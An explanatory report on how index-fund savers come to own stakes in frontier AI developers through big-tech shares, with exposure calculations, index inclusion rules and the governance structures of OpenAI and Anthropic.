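# Index funds, big-tech shares and shareholder votes on AI risk

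## What are index funds and shareholder votes, and who builds frontier AI?

An index fund holds the securities of a published index, such as the S&P 500 list of large US companies, rather than picking companies on their merits. Many people save for retirement through such funds. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia are among the largest members of the main US indexes, so these savers own small parts of the companies that build advanced AI systems, supply the chips for them or finance the firms that train them. Shares normally carry votes, and shareholders have begun to vote on AI, mostly on requests that a company report on some hazard of the technology. The savers hardly ever cast these votes themselves, and a few large fund managers vote for them instead.

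### From a saver's $10,000 to the boardroom

When a saver puts $10,000 into a fund that tracks the S&P 500, she owns units of the fund, and the fund owns the shares. A formula determines how much of her money goes into each company. *Index Funds*, an investor guide from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, explains that many indexes weight companies by market capitalization, the share price times the number of shares. If one company makes up 6% of the index and its shares cost $300 each, $600 of her money goes into that company. That buys two shares, which carry two votes at one vote per share.

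The asset manager, the firm that runs the fund, normally votes her two shares for her, together with those of all its other clients. The three largest managers of index funds are BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, known as the Big Three. Goswami (2025), in *Activist investors are losing the Big Three*, put their combined holding at roughly 20% of the US stock market.

According to BlackRock's *2026 Global Voting Spotlight* (2026), its clients held about $8.9 trillion of listed shares in June 2026, more than 90% of it in index strategies. Clients with over three quarters of the total left the voting to BlackRock's standard policy. Clients with $3.96 trillion of index money could choose a different policy, and those with about $923 billion, less than a quarter of the eligible money, did so. The law requires BlackRock to vote in line with the investment objectives of clients who delegate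 voting to it. US funds must disclose their votes each year on Form N-PX, a public filing due by the end of August.

Shareholders elect a company's board of directors, the board oversees the chief executive, and the managers under the chief executive run the business. In keeping with this division, BlackRock says that it does not prescribe actions to companies or direct their strategy. Even a large number of votes therefore gives a fund manager only indirect influence over the people who decide which AI model to train and when to release it.

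An ordinary investor who dislikes what a company does can sell the shares, but an index fund can't sell for that reason because it has to match its index. If it dropped a large company, its returns would drift away from the index's, which is what its investors pay it to avoid. If the company's share price falls, its weight in the index falls too, and the fund's holding loses value without anyone making a decision. A saver can leave the fund, but selling her units means selling a slice of every company in it, so no board could tell from the sale what she thinks about AI.

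The manager is left with stewardship, which consists of voting at shareholder meetings and talking privately with directors and executives. The industry calls these talks engagement. BlackRock counted 2,642 of them with 2,018 companies in the year to June 2026. In the same year, its stewardship team of a little over 60 people voted on 154,110 items at more than 12,000 companies. BlackRock does not file shareholder proposals or nominate directors, partly because of legal limits on large passive holders. It also does not announce its votes in advance or coordinate them with other investors.

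### What is on the ballot

Listed US companies hold a shareholder meeting once a year, mostly in spring. Center Forward's *Shareholder Proxy Process and Proxy Advisors* (2025) lists the usual business: electing directors, choosing the auditor and voting on top executives' pay. A shareholder can also submit a request, called a shareholder proposal, for all shareholders to vote on. An investor with as little as $2,000 of stock can file one after holding the stock for three years.

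Shareholder proposals attract most of the attention but make up very little of the ballot. In the year to June 2026, about 49% of the items BlackRock voted on worldwide concerned directors and boards, and 12% concerned executive pay. Shareholder proposals accounted for 982 items, less than 1% of the total.

The items also differ in legal force. Votes on directors bind the company, while votes on executive pay and shareholder proposals are advisory, so the board may lawfully ignore the result even when a majority votes in favour (Advisor Perspectives, 2026). However, the SEC requires companies to disclose whether and how they took the last pay vote into account.

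Some shareholder proposals are binding. The volume on shareholder proposals in Glass Lewis' *2026 Benchmark Policy Guidelines* describes binding proposals as rare in the United States, where they mostly take the form of changes to a company's bylaws, and as the norm in most other countries. (Glass Lewis is a proxy adviser, a firm that studies ballots and recommends votes to investors.) Shareholders of the British oil company BP passed two binding resolutions on climate disclosure, in 2015 and 2019. In April 2026 BP asked them to revoke both, which it would not have had to do if the votes had been advisory. The request needed 75% support and got about 47%, so the two resolutions still apply.

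This makes director elections the most powerful votes on the ballot, but the Big Three seldom use them against a board. Goswami reported, using figures from the data provider Diligent, that in contested elections at US companies in 2025 Vanguard backed 8.6% of the challengers, State Street 11% and BlackRock 14%. In the year to June 2026, BlackRock voted on nearly 68,000 director-election proposals worldwide, contested or not, and supported about 91% of them. Its main reasons for withholding support were a lack of independent directors, executive pay, the make-up of the board and directors with too many other jobs.

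### Why a losing vote can matter

An advisory proposal is not legally binding, whether it gets 30% or 51% of the vote. It works by influencing the directors, who learn from the vote how many of the shareholders who elect them disagree with them, and who will stand for election again.

Proxy advisers have turned this into rules of thumb. In the US volume of the same guidelines, Glass Lewis considers support for a shareholder proposal significant if it exceeds 30% of the votes cast. The board should then talk to shareholders about the issue and publish some response, though it need not do what the proposal asked. Above 50%, Glass Lewis expects clear action. For votes against a director or a management proposal, the threshold is 20%. If a board responds badly to such a vote, Glass Lewis may recommend voting against it the next time the topic comes up.

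A proposal that gets 30% of the vote can also have majority support among outside shareholders. Some technology companies have dual-class shares, which give founders more votes per share than everyone else. If founders control half the votes and cast them all against a proposal, 30% support overall means that 60% of the remaining votes were in favour. At such companies, Glass Lewis looks at how the outside shareholders voted, counting one vote per share.

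None of this is law, and the 30% line may soon matter less. Paul Weiss' *Glass Lewis Releases 2026 Benchmark Policy Guidelines*, a note by a corporate law firm, reports that from 2027 the adviser will replace its single set of recommendations with four, each for a different type of investor. Glass Lewis's clients together manage more than $40 trillion, but BlackRock says it follows no adviser's recommendations.

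Few proposals on social or environmental questions get near 30%. By BlackRock's count, median support for them at US companies was 6.7% in the year to June 2026, down from 13.0% two years earlier. Proposals about shareholders' own rights do far better. One at Starbucks, which asked for decisions by simple majority, got about 98% of votes. Most AI proposals count as environmental and social ones, and Glass Lewis puts its AI policy in its chapter on those issues.

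A typical proposal of this kind, at the home-improvement retailer Lowe's in May 2026, asked the company to report on the privacy risks of sharing sensitive customer data with third parties. BlackRock voted against it, saying Lowe's already had policies to deal with those risks. The proposal received about 9% support.

### Who builds frontier AI

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks across many subjects. Training them costs so much that few companies attempt it. The debate among shareholders is mostly about five American-owned developers. In December 2026, an index fund could own part of each one by a different route.

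| Developer | Status in December 2026 | Route for an index fund |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Unit of Alphabet, a listed company | Alphabet shares |
| Meta's AI laboratories | Unit of Meta, a listed company | Meta shares |
| xAI, renamed SpaceXAI | Part of SpaceX, listed since 12 June 2026 | SpaceX shares, if the fund's index includes them |
| Anthropic | Listed in its own right since 19 November 2026 | Anthropic shares, if the fund's index includes them; also shares of companies that invested in it, such as Alphabet |
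| OpenAI | Private | Only shares of companies that invested in it, such as Microsoft |

A fund's look-through exposure to an AI developer is the part of the fund's value that comes from holding shares in another company that owns a stake in the developer. Until June 2026, this was the only kind of stake an index fund had in xAI, Anthropic or OpenAI, and it is still the only kind for OpenAI.

xAI reached the stock market inside a rocket company. SpaceX merged with it in February 2026, as WHIO's *SpaceX joins the Nasdaq 100, clearing way for potential investment influx* (2026) recounts, and in May Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, announced the end of xAI as a separate company, according to finanzen.at's *SpaceX-Aktie im Rampenlicht* (2026). Whether a given saver owns any of it depends on her index. Nasdaq admitted SpaceX to its Nasdaq-100 index on 7 July. S&P Global, which runs the S&P 500,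 kept its existing rules and will wait at least 12 months before considering the company, as The Straits Times' *SpaceX set to join Nasdaq 100, paving way for wave of passive buying* (2026) reported. So the saver with $10,000 in an S&P 500 fund does not own SpaceX through it, while her neighbour with a Nasdaq-100 fund does.

Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) called Anthropic the first publicly traded frontier AI company. That is true only among companies whose main business is training frontier models, since Alphabet and Meta had been publicly traded for years and SpaceX had taken xAI public five months earlier. Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers founded in 2021, earns most of its income from its Claude models, as WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) notes, so its shareholders own little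 besides an AI developer.

OpenAI had planned a listing too. In late September 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed it until the company could "make confident safety decisions", as quoted in Marketplace's *OpenAI delayed its IPO. That makes private investors happy* (2026). Press reports since then have suggested a listing in 2027. In the meantime OpenAI raises money privately from investors including technology companies, sovereign wealth funds and some mutual funds. Ordinary index funds cannot invest, because the stock indexes they track contain only listed companies.

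### What people mean by AI risk

"AI risk" covers very different things in this debate. Some are harms that already occur in the ordinary running of a business: false or misleading content that AI systems produce or spread, the use of personal or copyrighted data to train them, and the electricity and water that data centres consume. Others are dangers that grow as models become more powerful. One such danger is misuse, for instance to carry out cyberattacks or develop weapons. Another is loss of control, in which AI systems act in ways their developers did not intend and cannot reliably stop.

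The companies acknowledge the second group. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic warned in the prospectus for its share sale that AI could behave unpredictably and advance faster than the means of overseeing it. Buyers of the shares therefore had notice of the danger before they bought.

Most shareholder votes on AI, though, have concerned the first group. An investor who votes for a report on misinformation is asking how a company handles its content. She may either support or oppose limits on training more powerful models. Support for a misinformation report, whether high or low, is therefore weak evidence of what investors think about misuse or loss of control.

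### What leverage depends on

How much index fund ownership can affect any of these risks depends on how many votes the fund managers hold, how willing they are to use them against a board, and how much power the listed company has over the AI developer. If any one of these is close to zero, the other two generally can't make up for it.

Some founders have extra votes, so a shareholder's percentage of the votes can differ from its percentage of the shares. Musk controls SpaceX and could outvote all its outside shareholders combined.

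Support for shareholder proposals varies by topic as well as by fund manager. BlackRock followed management's recommendation on about 88% of all items in the year to June 2026. It backed 87 of 664 shareholder proposals on governance and one of 318 on environmental and social matters.

The ballot names only the company, so shareholders can easily overlook how much power the company has over the AI developer. Alphabet owns Google DeepMind outright and can tell it what to do. Microsoft is a large investor in OpenAI, but the reorganization OpenAI completed in October 2025 left control with its nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, which then held a 26% stake, according to NDTV's *IPO Not On The Cards*. Microsoft's shareholders have no vote in the foundation.

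## How much of frontier AI does an index fund own?

In November 2026, a saver with $10,000 in an S&P 500 fund had about $3,080 in six technology companies. Roughly $30 to $40 of that was a stake in OpenAI, held through Microsoft, and perhaps $45 to $60 was a stake in Anthropic, held mainly through Amazon and Alphabet. The $3,080 comes directly from the index, but the OpenAI and Anthropic figures are calculated from valuations and stakes that changed several times during the year.

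The six companies are Nvidia, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Together they made up 30.8% of the index on 2 November 2026, according to finanzen.at's *These 6 Stocks Make Up a Big Share of the S&P 500* (2026), little changed from 30.2% in October 2024. Four days later, Apple made up over 7% and Nvidia and Microsoft about 6% each, according to finanzen.ch's *NVIDIA-Aktie unter Druck* (2026). That leaves roughly 11% for Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together.

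These weights change with share prices. By early October the three largest companies made up more than 21% of the index, a record according to Hindustan Times' *S&P 500 concentration hits record*. The nearest precedent was in the mid-1980s, when IBM, AT&T and ExxonMobil reached 13.4%. An S&P 500 fund is therefore spread less evenly across the American economy than its 500 names suggest, which matters for the argument that index investors own a bit of everything.

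### Developers, stakes and suppliers

Microsoft and Amazon invest in other AI developers and, like Alphabet and Meta, also have in-house teams that train their own models. A fund with 1% of Alphabet's shares has a claim on 1% of whatever Google DeepMind earns. That claim is hard to value in dollars because nobody trades shares in Google DeepMind alone, and Alphabet's share price also reflects search, advertising, cloud computing and its other businesses.

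Minority stakes, such as Microsoft's in OpenAI and Amazon's and Alphabet's in Anthropic, are easier to value because investors price each developer separately, OpenAI in private funding rounds and Anthropic on the stock market.

Nvidia is mainly a supplier. It sells the chips on which most developers train their models, and its quarterly revenue more than doubled in a year to $96.2 billion. Microsoft's spending on buildings and equipment also doubled, to $39.4 billion in the quarter to September 2026, and finanzen.ch notes that some of this money goes to Nvidia. A saver who owns Nvidia through her fund gains when AI companies spend more and loses when they cut back. But apart from some smaller investments Nvidia has made, its shares give her no stake in the companies that train the models.

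### How large the stakes are

Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring, a stake that Associated Press' *Microsoft beats Wall Street expectations with $81.3B revenue* (2026) valued at $135 billion. The stake fell to 25% in June 2026 and 24% in September, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026), which cites the news site TechCrunch. Microsoft did not explain the decline, but a stake usually shrinks like this because the company has issued new shares to others.

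The stake still gained value because OpenAI's valuation rose faster than Microsoft's percentage fell. OpenAI was valued at $852 billion in mid-2026, according to AskFuzz, which cites the broadcaster CNBC. At that valuation, a 24% stake is worth about $204 billion.

Amazon and Google both hold non-voting stakes in Anthropic. Amazon did not disclose its percentage, but in June 2026 Fortune (2026) cited estimates in the mid-to-high teens, while court documents put Google's at roughly 14%. Anthropic's prospectus later disclosed both figures. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* reports from the amended version of 17 November that Amazon would own 14.7% after the listing and Google 13.7%.

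Amazon made much of its investment in Anthropic through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. If Amazon exchanged all of them, it would own about 23.8% of the company, but it chose to keep a cap on its ownership and so holds the remaining notes as debt. Google's percentage rose from about 12.6% when Anthropic listed, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*. Google led a group of seven technology companies that bought $26 billion of shares privately at the offer price.

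Nvidia and Microsoft were also in that group. According to Sostav's *Amazon и Google получат почти 30% Anthropic после IPO*, Google and Nvidia invested $10 billion each. The prospectus lists only shareholders with at least 5% of the company, and it lists neither Nvidia nor Microsoft.

| Listed company | Developer | Stake | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | OpenAI | 24% in September 2026 | $204 billion, at OpenAI's $852 billion valuation |
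| Amazon | Anthropic | 14.7% in November 2026 | $159 billion, at the $83 offer price |
| Alphabet | Anthropic | 13.7% in November 2026 | $149 billion, at the $83 offer price |
| Nvidia | Anthropic | Under 5% in November 2026 | At least $10 billion, at the $83 offer price |

The Anthropic values are share counts multiplied by the share price. Taking 14.7% of Anthropic's headline valuation of $1.5 trillion would give $220 billion for Amazon, which is much too high. This is because the 14.7% is a percentage of the shares that exist after the listing, while the $1.5 trillion is fully diluted, meaning it also includes shares the company may have to issue later, for example to employees or holders of convertible notes.

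### From stakes to dollars in the fund

For each dollar in a fund, the look-through exposure to a developer is the sum, over all the listed companies that own part of the developer, of

index weight × stake × developer's value ÷ listed company's market value

The last three terms give the value of the listed company's stake in the developer as a fraction of the company's own value. The index weight is the fraction of the fund invested in that company.

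In an index weighted by market value, a company's weight is its market value divided by the total value of the index. Its market value therefore appears once above the line and once below it, and cancels:

(company's value ÷ index value) × stake × developer's value ÷ company's value = stake × developer's value ÷ index value

So the exposure is the dollar value of the stake divided by the dollar value of the whole index. The size of the company that holds the stake doesn't matter. If Microsoft were half as large but had the same stake in OpenAI, the saver would own about half as much Microsoft, but OpenAI would make up twice as large a share of Microsoft's value.

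The simple figure needs one last correction because the S&P 500, like most indexes, weights companies by their float, the shares that outside investors can readily trade. If founders hold 10% of a company's shares and the index excludes those shares, the exposure through that company is 90% of the simple figure. The correction is small for Microsoft, which has no controlling founder.

According to Mint's *Nvidia share price* (2025), the S&P 500 was worth $53.66 trillion on 12 August 2025 and Microsoft was worth $3.93 trillion. Microsoft therefore made up 7.3% of the index, so about $732 of the saver's $10,000 was in Microsoft. A stake in OpenAI worth $204 billion is 5.2% of Microsoft's value, and 5.2% of $732 is $38. The short formula gives the same answer, since $204 billion divided by $53.66 trillion is 0.38%, or $38 in $10,000.

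The $38 figure combines a stake from 2026 with a market total from 2025, so it is probably too high. Between August 2025 and mid-November 2026, Amazon's market value rose from $2.36 trillion to $2.79 trillion and Alphabet's from $2.46 trillion to $3.49 trillion, so the index has very likely grown too. Microsoft's weight of about 6% in November also suggests a lower figure. At that weight, $600 of the saver's money is in Microsoft, and if Microsoft is still worth about $3.93 trillion, $31 of that is OpenAI. Any OpenAI shares that other companies in the index own would add to this amount.

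At the offer price, Amazon's and Alphabet's stakes in Anthropic were worth $308 billion. Dividing that by the index's 2025 total gives $57 in every $10,000, or about $48 if the index has grown by a fifth. The float correction lowers both figures somewhat, because Amazon's and Alphabet's founders still own large blocks of shares. Converting all of Amazon's notes would raise both figures by around 40%. An S&P 500 fund therefore gives its investors more of Anthropic than of OpenAI, even though Anthropic is not in the index.

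The OpenAI figure is also only as reliable as the $852 billion valuation, which private investors negotiated and no market tests from day to day. Each additional $100 billion of valuation adds about $4 to the saver's exposure. Microsoft's accounts don't help much in valuing the stake. Microsoft (2026) reported all its equity and other investments at $36.3 billion in its annual report for the year to June 2026. This is far below the likely sale price of the OpenAI stake alone, because the investments line does not show the stake at the price of OpenAI's latest funding round.

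These amounts are small for one saver but add up across all savers. The Big Three hold roughly 20% of the whole US market. If they hold about the same share of Microsoft, their clients own nearly 5% of OpenAI through Microsoft. If they also hold that share of Amazon and Alphabet, their clients own nearly 6% of Anthropic through those two companies, a stake worth around $60 billion at the offer price.

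### What look-through exposure leaves out

A stake is only one way a developer's fortunes affect a listed company. Infobae reports that Microsoft took in $10 billion, almost 11% of its sales, from its commercial agreements with OpenAI in the quarter to September 2026. In October 2025, OpenAI promised to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. If OpenAI ran into serious trouble, Microsoft would lose a very large customer as well as the value of its shares in OpenAI, and the saver would probably lose more than $31 or $38.

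Anthropic has similar ties to its investors Amazon and Google. It made 47% of its 2025 sales through their cloud platforms, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). They also supply its computing power and compete with it in AI. By early 2026 Anthropic's long-term commitments exceeded $417 billion, and Sostav reports that it has agreed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years.

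A contract to sell computing power gives Amazon's shareholders revenue but no part of Anthropic. Still, such contracts mean that look-through exposure understates, probably by a lot, how much a fund's returns depend on the two developers.

### SpaceX and Anthropic enter the indexes

SpaceX, xAI's owner, sold $75 billion of shares in June 2026 at a valuation of nearly $1.75 trillion. Index providers used to wait weeks or months before adding new companies. Khaleej Times' *From SpaceX to Anthropic, markets have a new playbook for mega-share debuts* (2026) describes how Nasdaq and others rewrote their rules so that funds would buy very large newcomers within about 15 days of trading. Business Standard reports that SpaceX joined the Russell 1000, an index of large US companies, about a week after its debut and the Nasdaq-100 in less than a month.

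Index funds and small investors ended up with nearly half of the shares SpaceX sold. Traders knew the funds would have to buy, so they bought first, and the funds' demand did not always lift the price on the day. SpaceX's shares fell by nearly 7% on the day it joined the Nasdaq-100, as Reuters (2026) recalled in December.

A fund that holds SpaceX shares has a stake in its rocket, satellite and AI businesses. Like Google DeepMind, the AI business has no market price of its own.

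Anthropic followed on 19 November. NDTV Profit (2026) reports that it sold 980 million shares at $83 each, above its advertised range of $70 to $78, and raised $81.3 billion. The price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. The shares opened at $111.50 and ended the day at around $97. They later fell below $83 before recovering, so any dollar figure for the stakes in Anthropic goes out of date quickly.

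Each index has its own test for newcomers. Morningstar, a firm that researches and rates funds, went through them in an analysis that Asianet Newsable summarized:

- The Nasdaq-100 admits a newly listed company early if its total market value would put it among the index's 40 largest members. The company must wait at least 15 trading days. Anthropic qualifies, and Nasdaq set its entry for 21 December, the date of the index's annual overhaul.
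- FTSE Russell, which runs the Russell 1000, can add a large newcomer after five trading days. Anthropic's listing fell so close to the December review that FTSE Russell planned to wait for it. Business Standard gave the date for the Russell 1000 as 11 December, after the market closes.
- S&P's broad US indexes, which cover nearly the whole market, require either that 10% of the shares trade freely or that the freely traded shares are worth at least 10% of the index's 100th-largest company. Anthropic fails the first test. It passes the second comfortably, since the 100th-largest company would have to be worth over $800 billion for Anthropic to fail.
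- The S&P 500 requires a profit in the latest quarter and over the latest four quarters combined. With its existing one-year wait for new listings, this keeps Anthropic out until at least November 2027.

MSCI, whose indexes many world funds track, set Anthropic's entry for 30 November.

The S&P 500's profit test may keep Anthropic out for longer than the one-year wait does. Reuters reported from the confidential version of the prospectus that Anthropic had an operating loss of more than $8 billion in 2025, on revenue of nearly $4.6 billion. Its revenue has grown very fast, so a profit in 2027 is possible, but S&P doesn't have to admit the company as soon as it qualifies.

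### Why a small float means a small weight

Anthropic is worth $1.5 trillion, more than half as much as Amazon, but most funds that add it will hold very little of it at first. It sold $81.3 billion of shares, or 5.4% of its fully diluted value. The banks that ran the sale then used their option to sell more, which brought the total to $93.5 billion, or 6.2%. Founders, employees and earlier investors hold nearly all the rest, and many have signed lock-ups, agreements not to sell for a set period.

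Index funds can't buy shares that nobody is free to sell. Buying a fifth of Anthropic, in line with their share of the US market, would cost the Big Three alone $300 billion, more than three times the value of all the shares on offer. If indexes weighted Anthropic by its full market value, the funds would bid against each other for the few shares available and push the price up sharply. Index providers keep the funds' demand in line with supply by counting only the float, the shares that can be freely traded.

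In an index worth $60 trillion, a company worth $1.5 trillion would have a full weight of about 2.5%, or $250 of the saver's $10,000. With a 6% float, its weight would be 0.15%, or $15. In the same index, Amazon's and Alphabet's stakes would give her about $51 of Anthropic. So even in a broad fund that holds Anthropic directly, about three quarters of her exposure to it comes through Amazon and Alphabet. Her $15 of direct exposure does include votes, because the shares that Anthropic sold to the public carry one vote each.

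The weight will grow as lock-ups expire, even if the share price stays the same. Employees, who own about 15% of the company, could sell some of their shares from the first day. Amazon must keep its stake for six months to a year.

Nasdaq gives companies with small floats more weight than most index providers do. It is one of the few that base weights on total market value, and Morningstar expects the multiplier it applies to give Anthropic a larger weight than in most other indexes. More than 200 investment products with over $800 billion between them track the Nasdaq-100, so even a 1% weight would mean about $8 billion of Anthropic shares.

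The bank Berenberg estimated that index funds would need more than $19 billion of Anthropic shares in the first month, and the research firm Intropic put the purchases at 28% or 29% of the shares on sale in the offering. These purchases would equal little more than 1% of the company's fully diluted value and, on the rough assumption made earlier, less than a third of the stake that the Big Three's clients hold through Amazon and Alphabet.

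### What each fund holds

| Developer | S&P 500 fund | Nasdaq-100 fund | World fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Whole unit, inside Alphabet | Whole unit, inside Alphabet | Whole unit, inside Alphabet |
| Meta's AI laboratories | Whole unit, inside Meta | Whole unit, inside Meta | Whole unit, inside Meta |
| xAI | No SpaceX shares | Whole unit, inside SpaceX, since 7 July 2026 | Whole unit, inside SpaceX, if the fund's index has added it |
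| Anthropic | Indirectly, mainly through Amazon and Alphabet | Indirectly, and directly from 21 December 2026 | Indirectly, and directly from 30 November 2026 if the fund tracks a standard MSCI index |
| OpenAI | Indirectly, mainly through Microsoft | Indirectly, mainly through Microsoft | Indirectly, mainly through Microsoft |

The same developer can make up quite different shares of different funds. A world fund spreads its money over many countries, so the same stakes are a smaller share of the total. If its index is worth one and a half times the S&P 500, the $31 to $38 of OpenAI becomes $21 to $25. A Nasdaq-100 fund holds only about a hundred companies and excludes banks and other financial firms, so the technology companies that own the developers carry more weight.

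Many American savers hold a total-market fund, which tracks almost every listed US company, instead of an S&P 500 fund. The same large companies dominate both, but a total-market fund can add Anthropic within weeks of its listing, while an S&P 500 fund can't add it for at least a year.

OpenAI was still private in December 2026, having filed confidentially for a listing and then postponed it. If it goes public under the current rules, Nasdaq-100 funds could hold it directly within a month. S&P 500 funds would have to wait at least a year, and longer if OpenAI still couldn't show a profit.

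## What control do listed companies have over the AI developers they part-own?

Microsoft owns about a quarter of OpenAI but appoints none of its directors. Amazon and Alphabet together own more than a quarter of Anthropic, in shares that normally carry no votes. All three have contracts with the developers that give them some leverage. Alphabet can order Google DeepMind to delay a model, but nothing in the published terms lets any of the three companies do the same to OpenAI or Anthropic.

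### Developers inside a listed company

Alphabet's board appoints the company's chief executive, who decides who runs Google DeepMind. At its next meeting, the board could require outside testers to clear every new model before release, or cap spending on a training run, without needing anyone outside Alphabet to agree to the policy.

Meta's board has the same authority over Meta's AI laboratories, SpaceX's board over xAI, and the boards of Microsoft and Amazon over their in-house teams that train models. Microsoft gained some of its freedom to develop AI only in October 2025. ITPro's *Microsoft gives OpenAI restructuring plans the green light* reported that a new contract with OpenAI allows Microsoft to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI) alone or with other partners. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had publicly defined AGI as a system that does most economically valuable cognitive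 tasks at least as well as a human.

At Alphabet and Meta, founders hold enough votes to choose the board, so the company's full authority over its laboratory gives outside shareholders little power. But that authority does limit how the board can reply to them. If Alphabet's shareholders ask for a safety policy at Google DeepMind, the board can't truthfully say that the decision belongs to someone else, whereas Microsoft's board can say so about OpenAI.

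### OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI Group, which trains and sells OpenAI's models, is a public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI Group. Under the structure OpenAI adopted in October 2025, the Foundation appoints all of its directors and can remove any of them at any time.

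The size of a shareholder's stake in OpenAI Group does not determine whether it can name directors. Right after the restructuring, Microsoft owned slightly more of the company than the OpenAI Foundation did, 27% against 26%, but had no right to name a director. OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, said at the time that the nonprofit "remains in control of the for-profit", as quoted in Computing's *Microsoft takes 27% stake as OpenAI becomes public benefit corporation*.

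The Foundation also has a safety and security committee that can stop OpenAI from releasing a model, while Microsoft has no comparable power. OpenAI accepted the committee's power in talks with Delaware's attorney general, who could have challenged the restructuring. Most of the Foundation's directors also sat on OpenAI Group's board when the arrangement began, which weakens the check.

What Microsoft got was access to technology and revenue. Microsoft (2025) and OpenAI published the same summary of the October 2025 terms, and ITPro added some details:

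- Microsoft may use OpenAI's models and products through 2032. This includes models that come after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails".
- It may use OpenAI's research, meaning the confidential methods behind the models, through 2030 or until a panel of experts verifies AGI, whichever comes first.
- Until AGI, OpenAI would sell access to its models for outside software developers only through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.
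- Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing contracts, and OpenAI promised to buy much more from Azure.

Microsoft has a right to OpenAI's research, so it is far better informed about OpenAI than an ordinary shareholder would be, but this doesn't entitle it to stop OpenAI from training a model. The safety guardrails are conditions on Microsoft's own use of OpenAI's technology and don't restrict OpenAI. Azure's exclusive position has since ended, and OpenAI now also sells its models through Amazon's cloud.

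The expert panel decides when some of Microsoft's commercial rights run out. It does not decide whether a model is safe to release. Previously, OpenAI alone could declare that it had reached AGI, which would have let it end or change Microsoft's rights. Microsoft worried that OpenAI would do so too early, according to Fortune, so the two companies agreed to set up the panel jointly.

Microsoft's investment in OpenAI entitled it to little say in November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and gave Microsoft only minutes' notice. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave. Within five days Altman was back, with a mostly new board. Microsoft received a non-voting observer's seat on that board and gave it up in July 2024.

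So a large backer can make a developer's decision unworkable even when it has no vote on it. Microsoft probably had its strongest influence over OpenAI when it helped restore the company's chief executive, and it could do so because OpenAI's staff wanted the same thing. If Microsoft's board wanted to slow down a release, the staff might oppose it.

### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but it divides power differently. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the first public version of its prospectus, sets out five classes of common stock.

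| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other ordinary shareholders | One per share, but at most 49.9% of the total on general matters | Yes |
| F | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% of the total on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
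| N | Mainly business partners | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |

Amazon and Google are among the holders of Anthropic's Class N shares, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Amazon can't vote its Class N shares, but if it sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, such as an index fund, they generally convert to Class A and the buyer can vote them.

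Neither Amazon nor Google has a seat on Anthropic's board to make up for its lack of general voting rights. Amazon said in 2024 that its investment would not bring one, and court documents from 2025 recorded that Google had no votes, board seat or board observer. A saver's indirect stake in Anthropic through Amazon and Alphabet therefore carries no general vote at Anthropic, even though her fund manager can vote at Amazon's annual meeting.

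Class A shares carry votes, and funds that hold Anthropic directly will own some, but they can't outvote the founders. Libnanews' *Anthropic* explains, based on the final prospectus, that the Class F share's votes adjust so that they always equal 50.1% of the total. If there are 10 billion Class A shares, the Class F share carries about 10.04 billion votes. If Anthropic issues another billion Class A shares, that rises to about 11.04 billion.

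Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, and a majority normally decides. No founder, including chief executive Dario Amodei, controls it alone. If the founders can't reach a majority, the share's votes generally follow the split among Class A holders, provided enough of them have voted. Outside investors could decide the outcome only in that case.

The founders would have a large say even in a deadlock, because they also own Class A shares. Their holdings, which *Anthropic IPO* (Financial Express, 2026) takes from the amended prospectus, add up to about 1.7 billion shares, including stock options and some shares that Amodei votes on others' behalf. Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares in the public offering (Anthropic, 2026). The founders therefore have more Class A votes than all buyers in the offering combined, although earlier investors also hold Class A shares.

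If the number of eligible founders stays below three for 90 days in a row, Anthropic takes back the Class F share after another 450 days. Class A holders would then decide general matters and elect the directors whom the Trust doesn't choose. That could be decades away, since all seven founders are still at the company.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Class T share belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has five seats for trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. The Trust's main power is to elect and remove directors. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the Trust could initially elect one of five directors. That number was to rise to two and then three as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. By the time of the 2026 prospectus, the Trust's directors held a majority of the board's authorized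 seats.

The Trust doesn't run Anthropic or set its strategy. It can't dismiss Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes. To stop the company from releasing a model they thought was dangerous, the trustees would have to persuade the directors they had elected to block the release, or replace them with directors who would. The 2023 design also gave the trustees advance notice of some important board actions, so they could step in before the board acted.

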